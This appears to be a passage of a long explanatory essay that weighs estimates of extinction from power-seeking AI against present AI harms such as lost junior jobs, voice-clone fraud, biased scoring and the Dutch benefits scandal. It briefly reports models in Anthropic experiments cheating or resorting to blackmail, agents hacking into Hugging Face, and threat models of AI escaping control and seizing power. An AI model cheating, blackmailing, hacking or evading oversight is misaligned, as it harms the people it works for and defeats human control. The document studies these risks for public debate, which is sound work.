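| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
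| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's overall estimate is the product of his six figures:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. Raising either of the 40 percent premises to 80 percent would alone bring the result to 10.3 percent. If the first five premises all go up by ten percentage points, the result is 12 percent, and if they all go down by ten, it is 1.8 percent. Few people could say whether their confidence in such a premise was 40 percent or 50 percent. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and he admitted that his central estimate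 moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood.

The superforecasters put the overall risk at about 1 percent. Multiplying their medians for each premise gives only 0.2 percent, because the median of a group's overall answers needn't equal the product of its medians. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Their figures imply a 42 percent chance that the first three premises all hold, compared with 21 percent for his. They were less worried than he was about what happens next, especially about whether people would let the damage grow until they had lost control of everything. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* notes that their medians still imply roughly a 10 percent chance of a trillion dollars of damage.

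Some people in the camp think that the method makes the answer too low, because multiplying enough fractions gives a small number and people hesitate to give any single premise 99 percent. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when he could have asked what must go right for people to be safe. The second question makes survival the outcome that needs many things to go well. Carlsmith tried a similar version and still got about 5 percent, but he conceded that he had grown used to his original premises. He also said that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He thanks Hubinger, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, among others, for comments.

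Narayanan and Kapoor made a more damaging complaint in a 2024 essay, which is that forecasters have no past extinctions by AI to count and no tested theory of how one would happen. Insurers can estimate the risk of fire because houses have burned down before, and astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid because they understand orbits. Forecasters of extinction by AI have to rely on personal judgment, and someone who is good at forecasting elections may be no good at this. The complaint applies to low numbers too. Carlsmith gave it as one reason for not moving his estimate far towards those of the superforecasters, whose record on questions about the distant future is thin. He defended his figures as a way to communicate his guesses and help people disagree productively. They have done that, but a figure such as 5 percent is worth very little as a measurement of the danger.

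### From "a priority" to "everyone dies"

The people called doomers differ widely in how likely they think extinction from AI is. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, published in May 2023, says that reducing this risk should be "a global priority". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of other researchers, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability, date or policy, so someone who put the risk at 1 percent and someone who put it at 90 percent could both sign it.

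Klainerman finds it paradoxical that some of the people racing hardest to build the technology signed the warning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the warning should be taken seriously because many of the experts who signed it were independent of the industry. Neither point shows how large the risk is, and the signatories did not say how large they thought it was.

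Bengio gave a figure of about 20 percent in 2023, which covered both machines slipping out of control and people using the technology against humanity. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10 percent within a decade was not unreasonable, and also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

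Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is a far stronger claim than Carlsmith's revised estimate, though the figures are similar. Hubinger was talking about the death of every human within the next ten years. Carlsmith allowed until 2070 and counted a permanent loss of power as a catastrophe even if everyone survived. Financial Express notes that Hubinger was giving his personal view and not Anthropic's. Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 50 percent in October, but only if somebody creates superintelligence. LeCun has put the risk below 0.01 percent, less than the chance of an asteroid wiping us out.

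Yudkowsky has put the risk above 95 percent. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argue that AI has no reason to stop improving at the human level and that developers grow neural networks without understanding what happens inside them. They compare training with evolution, which shaped our ancestors to eat energy-rich food but produced a species that invented artificial sweeteners, which taste sweet but provide little or no energy. In the same way, they argue, a superintelligence would want things that merely went along with high scores in training, and very few of those things would require living humans.

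Yudkowsky and Soares are predicting what happens if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. They don't claim that somebody must. Soares told Scripps News that he thinks the death of literally everyone is "the most likely outcome". The comparison with evolution is good support for the claim that training can produce goals nobody intended, but weaker support for near-certain extinction, because developers can notice a problem and try again, which evolution couldn't do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the attempt that matters is the first one with a system strong enough to defeat humanity, and that there won't be a second. The argument then depends on how much warning people would get, which is also where the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith.

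### What surveys of experts find

Some of these people are famous because of their views, so they are a poor guide to what experts in general think. The most quoted survey is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals. AI Impacts asked one group for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among the 1,321 people who got this wording was 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean as 16.2 percent, which is higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Two other groups got different wordings, and the median for every wording was 5 or 10 percent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

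Critics say that the wording of the survey question influences the answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the question's framing and to the influence of effective altruism on the debate. A person who has never thought about extinction may well write 5 percent because it looks like a small number. Wording does matter in these surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that the same researchers gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2116, although the two questions are nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that people optimistic about the field's potential may be more likely to end up in such samples.

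A team at University College London avoided the problem by not mentioning extinction. It asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that most were not preoccupied with the existential threat. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance when asked and still worry more about something else.

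More recently, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of all people died within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

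Estimates of extinction would presumably be lower than those. In an earlier tournament, held by the same institute in 2022, the AI experts gave a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe on that scale by 2100 and a 3 percent chance of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Superforecasters gave about 2 percent and 0.4 percent.

Discussion doesn't seem to close these gaps. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to discuss the question for eight weeks. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group ended up putting the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at around 20 percent and the sceptics at around 0.1 percent, both close to where they had started.

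People who choose to attend events about extinction give much higher estimates. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was between 40 and 60 percent before anyone had spoken. Even among 59 leaders and thinkers of the extinction-risk camp, surveyed before a summit in February 2026, the median was 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, so most of them think humanity will probably avoid both.

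### Ban it, slow it down or build it

People with similar fears support very different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban building superintelligence in the United States and halt work on other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had written rules. Data for Progress described the bill to more than 1,300 likely voters, and 68 percent supported it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Voters can support such a ban to protect jobs or children without expecting human extinction.

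Others want to slow down. By 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", 267 of them anonymously, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in a personal essay that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports both his warning and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's response that America can't pause because China won't. Bessent rejects a pause even though he is reportedly one of the people in the administration most worried about the danger.

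Some of the people called doomers build AI systems themselves. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly." Hubinger works for him, and Jacob Coxon resigned from the company over the same fear. Alex Turner, who worked on how to prevent extinction at Google DeepMind, left in June.

### Who fits which meaning?

The widest of AISafety.info's three senses of "doomer" is too broad to mean a fringe. It covers anyone who thinks extinction is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifice. Carlsmith, Bengio and Hubinger all fit, and so does Hinton by his adjusted estimate of 10 to 20 percent. The signatories of the 2023 statement, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, also fit if they meant what they signed. Many of the researchers who answered 5 percent might also qualify, although their answers don't show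 that they would give anything up to reduce the risk.

Far fewer people think extinction is probable. Yudkowsky and Soares do, at least if the race continues, and Irving is on the border because his estimate is 50 percent. Of the senses of "doomer", this one is closest to what hostile writers usually mean.

None of them is a doomer in the sense used in climate debates, where the word means someone who has given up. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, the most pessimistic of them, titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts extinction only if someone builds superhuman AI.

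## What do critics of present harms object to?

Critics of present harms mostly object to harms that have already happened, so they don't need to forecast a disaster, but they have to show that AI was the cause, which is often difficult. A graduate who can't find work may be competing with software or may just be looking in a bad year, and someone who has lost their savings to a phone scam rarely learns whether the caller used AI.

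### Fewer first jobs

Irene Chang graduated from Georgia Tech in May 2026 with a degree in industrial and systems engineering. By August she had sent about 450 applications and done about 19 interviews, but had received no offers. She told KERA News (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that AI can do entry-level work very efficiently, and she thinks this may be part of her problem.

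The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson has an explanation for why AI would hurt people like her first. Language models learn from text, so they are good at the sort of knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, which is also most of what new graduates know. Older workers also know things that nobody wrote down, such as which client always pays late, and software can't easily copy that knowledge.

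The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month at the same set of firms. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If young people's employment in the exposed jobs had kept pace, it would also have grown by 10 percent. The shortfall is therefore

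1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

or 19 percent. By the same measure it was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms seem to have made the change mostly by hiring fewer young people, and not by dismissing the ones they had.

Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent over the same period, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Shyam Sankar, the Palantir executive who mocked predictions of mass unemployment, is right that it hasn't happened.

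It is also unclear how much of the 19 percent is due to AI. In a summary of their results, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the Stanford team call the figures descriptive. They note that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that part of it predates widespread use of generative AI, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that many studies have blamed AI for the effects of working from home. Junior employees need supervision and learn by sitting near people who know more, and both are harder when everyone is at home. Firms may therefore have decided that juniors are no longer worth the trouble. Jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with, so a study that looks only at AI may be measuring the effect of remote work.

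To separate the effects of AI and remote work, they used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. AI exposure alone predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points by 2025 in juniors' share of new hires in highly exposed occupations, relative to barely exposed ones. Remote work alone predicted about the same fall. When they included both in one calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often couldn't be distinguished from zero.

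The timing may support them, since the Harvard economist David Deming told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap after controlling for remote work, partly with data that Lambert and Schindler gave them. Remote work also wouldn't obviously explain why they found losses concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people use it to assist with their work.

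The two teams measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Lambert and Schindler studied the share of new hires who were juniors, and their data end in 2025. The Stanford team counted people in jobs until mid-2026, when many more firms were using AI. *You’re (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used government data and also found that early-career employment and hiring were weaker in industries more exposed to AI. The timing was consistent with ChatGPT affecting hiring immediately, but in some of the estimates the trends shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

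A third group of results is more reassuring. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, reasoned that if AI was keeping graduates out of work, the effect should appear in the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for jobs and many firms had adopted the technology. They found that unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August wasn't unusually high compared with earlier summers, and hadn't risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. They also found no significant increase when they included people who said they wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed. Finding work in summer was already hard, since earlier summer unemployment averages had ranged from 6.3 to 7.8 percent since 2022, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*.

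This is compatible with the Stanford figures. A graduate who wanted to be a data analyst and now works in a café is employed, and young people's employment in the less exposed jobs did grow. She may still have lost something, since people learn in their first jobs the work that later ones require.

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. Most expected AI to make no difference to their hiring over the next two years, but 31 percent expected to hire fewer entry-level employees because of it and only 5.5 percent expected to hire more. For experienced employees, the figures were 25 and 10 percent. Firms with falling revenue were especially likely to say that AI would reduce their hiring, which suggests that some managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

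It is plausible but unproven that AI has made it harder for some young people to get a first job. Lambert and Schindler contrast their conclusion with the "AI-doomer" view. They seem to use the term in its loose sense, to mean the belief that AI is destroying junior jobs.

### Work under software, and the work behind it

Software manages many people who keep their jobs. It may assign their shifts, time their tasks, score their performance or recommend dismissing them. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms, published in 2025, about 90 percent of American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, compared with an average of 79 percent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Many of these tools are simple and some make work easier to organise, but nearly two-thirds of the managers surveyed had some concern about them, such as unclear accountability for wrong decisions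 or difficulty following the software's logic.

Several Uber drivers took this complaint to court in the Netherlands, where Uber has its international headquarters. Uber had closed their accounts after its systems flagged them for fraud, and the drivers said nobody had told them what they were supposed to have done. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for the drivers, because Uber had not shown that the human review was more than symbolic. European law gives people rights when a machine alone makes an important decision about them, and those rights still apply if an employee approves the decision without properly reviewing it.

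Other workers make the systems possible. A language model trained on the internet will repeat the worst of it unless it is trained not to, which requires many examples that people have read and labelled. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had sent such work to Sama, a contractor whose employees in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. They read and labelled descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. One man told Perrigo that he had recurring visions after reading one of the passages. Sama said it offered counselling, but the workers said it wasn't enough.

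The filter did protect ChatGPT's users, but critics object that the people who did the work behind it bore most of the burden and were paid a small fraction of the $12.50 an hour OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama.

### Fraud with a familiar voice

Voice-cloning software can learn what makes a person's voice distinctive from a recording, sometimes only a few seconds long, and then produce new sentences in that voice. Similar software can put one person's face on another's in a video, even during a live call. Criminals use these imitations in old frauds, such as pretending to be a grandchild who needs bail or a chief executive urgently ordering a money transfer. These frauds depend on the victim trusting the caller, and people tend to trust a voice they know.

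In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in London. He suspected fraud until he joined a video call with the financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were faked. He made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million before he checked with head office.

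Careful listening offers only limited protection against artificial speech. In 2023 researchers at University College London played real and artificial speech to 529 people, who recognised the artificial speech only 73 percent of the time. Training them helped only slightly. The companies that sell voice-cloning software could do more. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no technical way to ensure that the speaker had agreed to the cloning.

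The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025. In that year's report, it counted complaints involving AI separately for the first time. About 22,000 complaints involved AI, and they accounted for roughly $893 million, or about 4 percent of the reported losses.

That figure could be wrong in either direction. The FBI depends on what victims report, and many never report anything. Someone who hears a perfect imitation of their daughter may never learn it was fake, while someone fooled by a skilled human mimic may blame AI. The complaints also can't show how much the criminals would have stolen without AI, because a fake investment scheme might have worked just as well if a person had written the messages. The $893 million is best read as the total losses in cases where victims or investigators believed AI was involved, not as the amount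 AI added to fraud.

### Equal accuracy, unequal mistakes

An AI system can be equally accurate for two groups of people and still treat one of them much worse. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and the employer uses software to choose whom to interview. In each group, 500 applicants are qualified and 500 are not.

| | Qualified, interviewed | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, interviewed | Unqualified, rejected | Correct decisions |
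|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 480 | 20 | 80 | 420 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Group B | 420 | 80 | 20 | 480 | 900 of 1,000 |

The software is 90 percent accurate for both groups, but it wrongly rejects 20 of the 500 qualified people in group A (4 percent) and 80 of the 500 in group B (16 percent). A qualified person from group B is therefore four times as likely to lose the chance of an interview. The software's mistakes mostly help applicants in group A and mostly hurt those in group B, which an employer who checked only the overall accuracy would not notice.

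This can happen without anyone intending it, because such software learns from past decisions. If managers used to overlook good candidates from group B, the software will learn to overlook them too. Removing race or sex from the data often doesn't help, because a postcode or the name of a school can reveal much the same thing.

American courts have used software called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica checked its scores for more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. Overall accuracy was similar for black and white defendants. But among people who weren't charged with a new crime in the next two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of the black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of the white ones. The company that made COMPAS answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending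 whatever a person's race. Both claims were largely true. Researchers then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can satisfy both standards of fairness. Critics object that a software company often chooses between the standards without telling anyone.

Recent tests of hiring software have found bias in different directions. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington gave three language models real CVs with the names changed. The models preferred names associated with white people in 85 percent of the tests and names associated with black people in 9 percent. A year later Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested several newer chat models in more realistic hiring situations and found that they often favoured black and female candidates, by up to 12 percent. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the model and the instructions,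 so an employer can't know what a particular product will do without testing it.

Derek Mobley, a black man over 40, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday, and in May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed other applicants over 40 to join his claim of age discrimination. The ruling didn't decide whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies. Applicants like Mobley rarely have any way to find out, because they don't see the scores of the people who got interviews.

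The Dutch childcare benefits scandal went much further. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit claims for risk of error or fraud, and officials checked the highest-scoring claims. Not having Dutch nationality could raise a score. The officials couldn't see why the model had picked a family. They often treated small mistakes, such as a missing signature, as fraud, stopped the payments and demanded back everything the family had received, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Parents lost their homes and marriages. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December, and the government resigned a month later.

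The model caused only part of the harm. Dutch law made the penalties harsh, officials also pursued families that no software had flagged, and the courts upheld many of the demands for years. A fairer model would have spread the same cruel treatment more evenly across families. But officials used the model to help decide whom to suspect, and this made the suspicion harder for families to challenge because nobody could explain it to them.

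### Surveillance, sexual deepfakes, energy and war

Facial recognition lets the police search for a person among millions of photographs, and an innocent person can be the closest match. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in 2020 for a theft he hadn't committed, after software matched his driving licence photo to a blurred image from a shop camera. When he settled his lawsuit in 2024, the police agreed not to arrest people based on a match alone. Many critics worry more about accurate systems, because a government could use them to follow everyone who attends a protest.

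Sexual deepfakes are fake sexual images of real people, usually women and girls, and they have become much easier to make. The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026.

Data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, which expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. Much of that electricity runs ordinary websites and storage, though AI is the main reason for the growth. The global figure is also of little use to people who live beside a new data centre and worry about their water supply or electricity bills.

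Critics fear that military officers will approve a machine's suggestions without properly checking them. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that analysts consult. If the officers' account is right, the human review was symbolic, as Uber drivers complained it was in their case, and people died as a result.

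### Too powerful or oversold?

Critics of present harms disagree about how capable AI is. Some think it is powerful and that the companies and governments using it face too few rules. Others think it doesn't work nearly as well as its makers claim, and does harm because people rely on it anyway.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the second argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They regard "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies. In their view, a chatbot produces likely sequences of words without understanding them, and readers supply the meaning. They don't expect such a system to do a nurse's or a teacher's job well, but they expect managers to buy it anyway and make the remaining staff fix its mistakes for less pay. They also reject the fear that AI will destroy humanity, because they think people who hold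 it exaggerate what the technology can do, just as its promoters do.

What happened at the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, fits their argument. In 2023, it decided to close its helpline shortly after the staff voted to unionize, and direct people to a chatbot called Tessa instead. Tessa gave users advice on counting calories and losing weight, which is dangerous for people with eating disorders, and the charity took it offline. People in need lost a service because somebody believed software could replace it.

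Fraud and hacking are harder to explain in this way. The Arup employee lost the company's money because the fakes were good, and the OpenAI agents had to be fairly good at hacking to break into Hugging Face. Bender and Hanna may still be right that these systems don't understand anything, but people can lose money to them anyway.

Better technology would reduce some of these harms and worsen others. Bad advice like Tessa's and arrests like Robert Williams's would become less likely, but cloned voices would fool more people, and a government could watch its citizens more closely. The effect on junior jobs depends on whose evidence is right. If AI is replacing young workers, better AI will probably replace more of them. If remote work is the cause, as Lambert and Schindler think, AI has been wrongly blamed, and sceptics could fairly call that hype as well.

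Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, took a position between the two in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. They argued that software which claims to predict people's lives, such as who will commit a crime or do well in a job, often barely works and may never work well, because the future depends on things nobody can measure. They considered systems that generate text and images immature but useful. This distinction fits most of the cases better than a single verdict on all AI. It also matters for policy, because a government can reasonably ban a product that can't do what its seller claims, while a product that works may need only rules about who can use it and for what.

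AlgorithmWatch, a German and Swiss organisation that investigates automated decisions, is on the "powerful" side. Setting out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that highly capable models already need urgent governance. They take long-term risks seriously along with present ones, but focus on discrimination, the working conditions of people who train AI, the spread of data centres, and the protection of elections. They found that, during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, chatbots' safeguards against misinformation often failed to recognise and protect regional candidates.

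Loi and colleagues give several reasons for this order of priorities. They argue that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it, and ask only how to make it safe. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they distrust numerical estimates of its danger. Some philosophers count the people who might live in the far future, so that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any injustice to people alive today. Loi and colleagues object that no number of possible future people can cancel a person's rights. They also think protecting rights now may help against existential threats later, because if abuses weaken democracies, and weak democracies can't cooperate, nobody will be able to deal with such a threat. They admit that it would take more research to show that forecasters neglect dangers like this.

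The critics' objection to counting future people is a good reply to the philosophers who count them, but much of the extinction-risk camp doesn't need that argument. Someone who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that AI will kill all 8.3 billion people now alive can ignore future generations and still expect, on average, 83 million deaths. AlgorithmWatch's stronger reply is that the 1 percent is a guess, whereas the Dutch tax authority could have looked up how many families it was accusing.

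## How do the two kinds of concern differ?

The Dutch families could name the agency that had wronged them, show what it had taken and demand it back. People who fear extinction can't point to any victims yet, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to compensate. The table compares the two concerns on five points.

| | Present harms | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Court rulings, complaints, statistics, tests of products | Arguments, forecasts, experiments on today's models |
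| Victims | Particular people, often ones with little power | Everyone |
| Can anyone undo it? | Sometimes | No |
| Who is to blame? | Whoever built or used the system | Companies racing to build systems they can't control |
| Usual remedy | Liability, audits, labour law | Limits on building certain systems |

In practice most of these contrasts are less sharp than a table makes them look.

### Records and forecasts

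The computer scientist Andrew Ng once said he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. His point was that nobody could usefully work on the problem when nobody had set foot there yet. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes the remark to illustrate why some researchers prefer problems they already understand.

Others think there is no existential threat to study. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" and compares it with earlier panics. In 1964 *The New Republic* announced an age of famine, and by the early 1970s some writers were saying that the earth, which now has more than 8 billion people, couldn't sustain 4 billion.

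Those failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who confidently predicts disaster. They are a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because plant breeders who took the threat of famine seriously helped prevent it by developing crops with higher yields. A record of extinction predictions also can't include a correct one, since nobody would be alive to add it.

Critics of present harms make forecasts too. *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026), an Atlanta Journal-Constitution column by a former software developer, doubts many of the doom scenarios but asks what will happen to millions of workers if AI can do much of their work. It notes that technology companies had announced more than 161,000 layoffs that year, and admits that AI didn't cause all of them. The column extrapolates from a disputed record, but not nearly as far as a forecast of extinction does.

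People who warn of extinction have some evidence from existing systems, such as Anthropic's experiments in which models cheated or resorted to blackmail. Researchers can test separate steps of the argument this way, but they can't test its conclusion, because only the catastrophe itself would be decisive.

Insiders' statements are another kind of evidence. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) defends Jacob Coxon against false claims about his career but rejects his scenario. Marcus thinks Coxon was in a position to know what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking, but that some of his claims were speculative and others were outside his expertise. That seems right. Coxon's posts are good evidence that many of the people building AI are frightened, but much weaker evidence that their fear is justified.

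### Who suffers, and who pays?

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, explains in The Indian Express' *‘Ethics precedes regulation’* why biased systems tend to fail people who are already badly off. Marginalised groups appear less often in the data, so models learn less about what those groups need. She says healthcare systems in the United States fail women more often, particularly Black women.

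Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, thinks talk of extinction puts the wrong victims first. According to Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she contrasts the harm that marginalised people already suffer with harm that very powerful people might suffer one day. This contrast may help explain whose fears get attention, since a billionaire has little reason to fear benefit officials or hiring software. But it doesn't describe extinction well, because extinction would kill marginalised people too.

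The two concerns also differ in whether anyone can respond after the harm is done. A court can award damages to a rejected job applicant or restore a driver's account, but it can't give a family back the years it spent in debt or help a person who has died in an airstrike. Although plenty of present harms are permanent for their victims, other people survive and can change the law so that the same harm doesn't happen again. The Dutch government fell over the benefits scandal, and the Detroit police changed their rules after Robert Williams's lawsuit. An extinction would leave nobody to make such changes.

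The difference between the two concerns affects the remedy. Liability works after the damage, when the victim sues, the company pays and other companies take more care. But a company can't lose more than everything it has, so an accident that bankrupts it and an accident that kills everyone cost its shareholders the same amount. Even a very strict liability law would therefore give companies too little reason to avoid the worst accidents, which is why many people in the extinction-risk camp want rules that apply before anyone builds a dangerous system. Critics of present harms also want some rules of this kind, such as audits of hiring software before employers use it, but courts and labour inspectors can also remedy many of the harms that concern them.

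Both camps mostly blame companies. They differ more over how to describe the AI systems those companies have made. People who worry about extinction often describe an AI system as having goals and acting on them. Many critics of present harms dislike this description because they suspect it excuses the companies.

### Expected deaths

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, lists four things people can mean by "risk". It can be an unwanted event, the cause of one, the probability of one, or the probability multiplied by the consequences. Kasirzadeh illustrates the last meaning with a chatbot that gives medical advice. If it has a 1 percent chance of giving bad advice, and the average liability claim is $500,000, each consultation has an expected cost of $5,000.

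The same multiplication gives 83 million expected deaths for a 1 percent chance of extinction. That is about as many people as die on the world's roads in 70 years, which is why a person can think extinction very unlikely and still put it first. The figure is an average and not a prediction, since either everyone dies or nobody does. Over thousands of consultations, a hospital's actual results will be close to the average, but there are no repeated trials for human extinction.

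The expected number of deaths also depends on the probability assigned to extinction. Yann LeCun puts it below 0.01 percent, which gives fewer than 830,000 expected deaths, below the number killed on the world's roads each year. Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent gives 830 million, so people who agree about the arithmetic can still differ by a factor of a thousand.

To choose a policy, a government needs to know how much it would reduce the risk, as well as how large the risk is. Suppose a billion-dollar programme could lower the risk by a hundredth, from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. It would save 830,000 lives on average, at about $1,200 each. If the risk was only 0.01 percent, the same proportional cut would save 8,300 lives on average, at about $120,000 each. American regulators often accept costs of several million dollars for each life they expect a rule to save, so even a risk at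 LeCun's upper limit could justify the programme. But nobody knows whether any particular programme would lower the risk by a hundredth, or at all. A programme might even raise the risk if it taught companies how to build more powerful systems.

The most common objection is that the probabilities are invented. People who use them usually reply that governments have to decide what to do even without a number, and that a government that lets companies carry on is acting as if the risk is tolerable. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks ignoring the danger is neutral, but it isn't a reason to trust the figure of 83 million. A range from under a million to hundreds of millions would be more honest.

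A related worry is that the method can justify almost anything. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and promises to use magic to save an enormous number of lives. However unlikely you find this, he can always name a number large enough for the sum to favour paying him. Eliezer Yudkowsky himself named this puzzle Pascal's mugging. The extinction-risk camp can answer that 1 percent is not a vanishingly small probability, and that people sensibly insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that in any year. But insurers know how often houses burn, and if the true risk from AI might be one in a million or one in a billion, the comparison with the mugger becomes much harder to dismiss.

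Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the AI industry has been setting the terms of the debate, so it objects to the framing of claims like Hubinger's and not to the numbers. On this view, anyone who argues over whether the figure is 1 percent or 10 percent has already accepted that machines with such powers are a serious prospect. This explains why some sceptics won't give a number, but it doesn't show that the prospect isn't serious.

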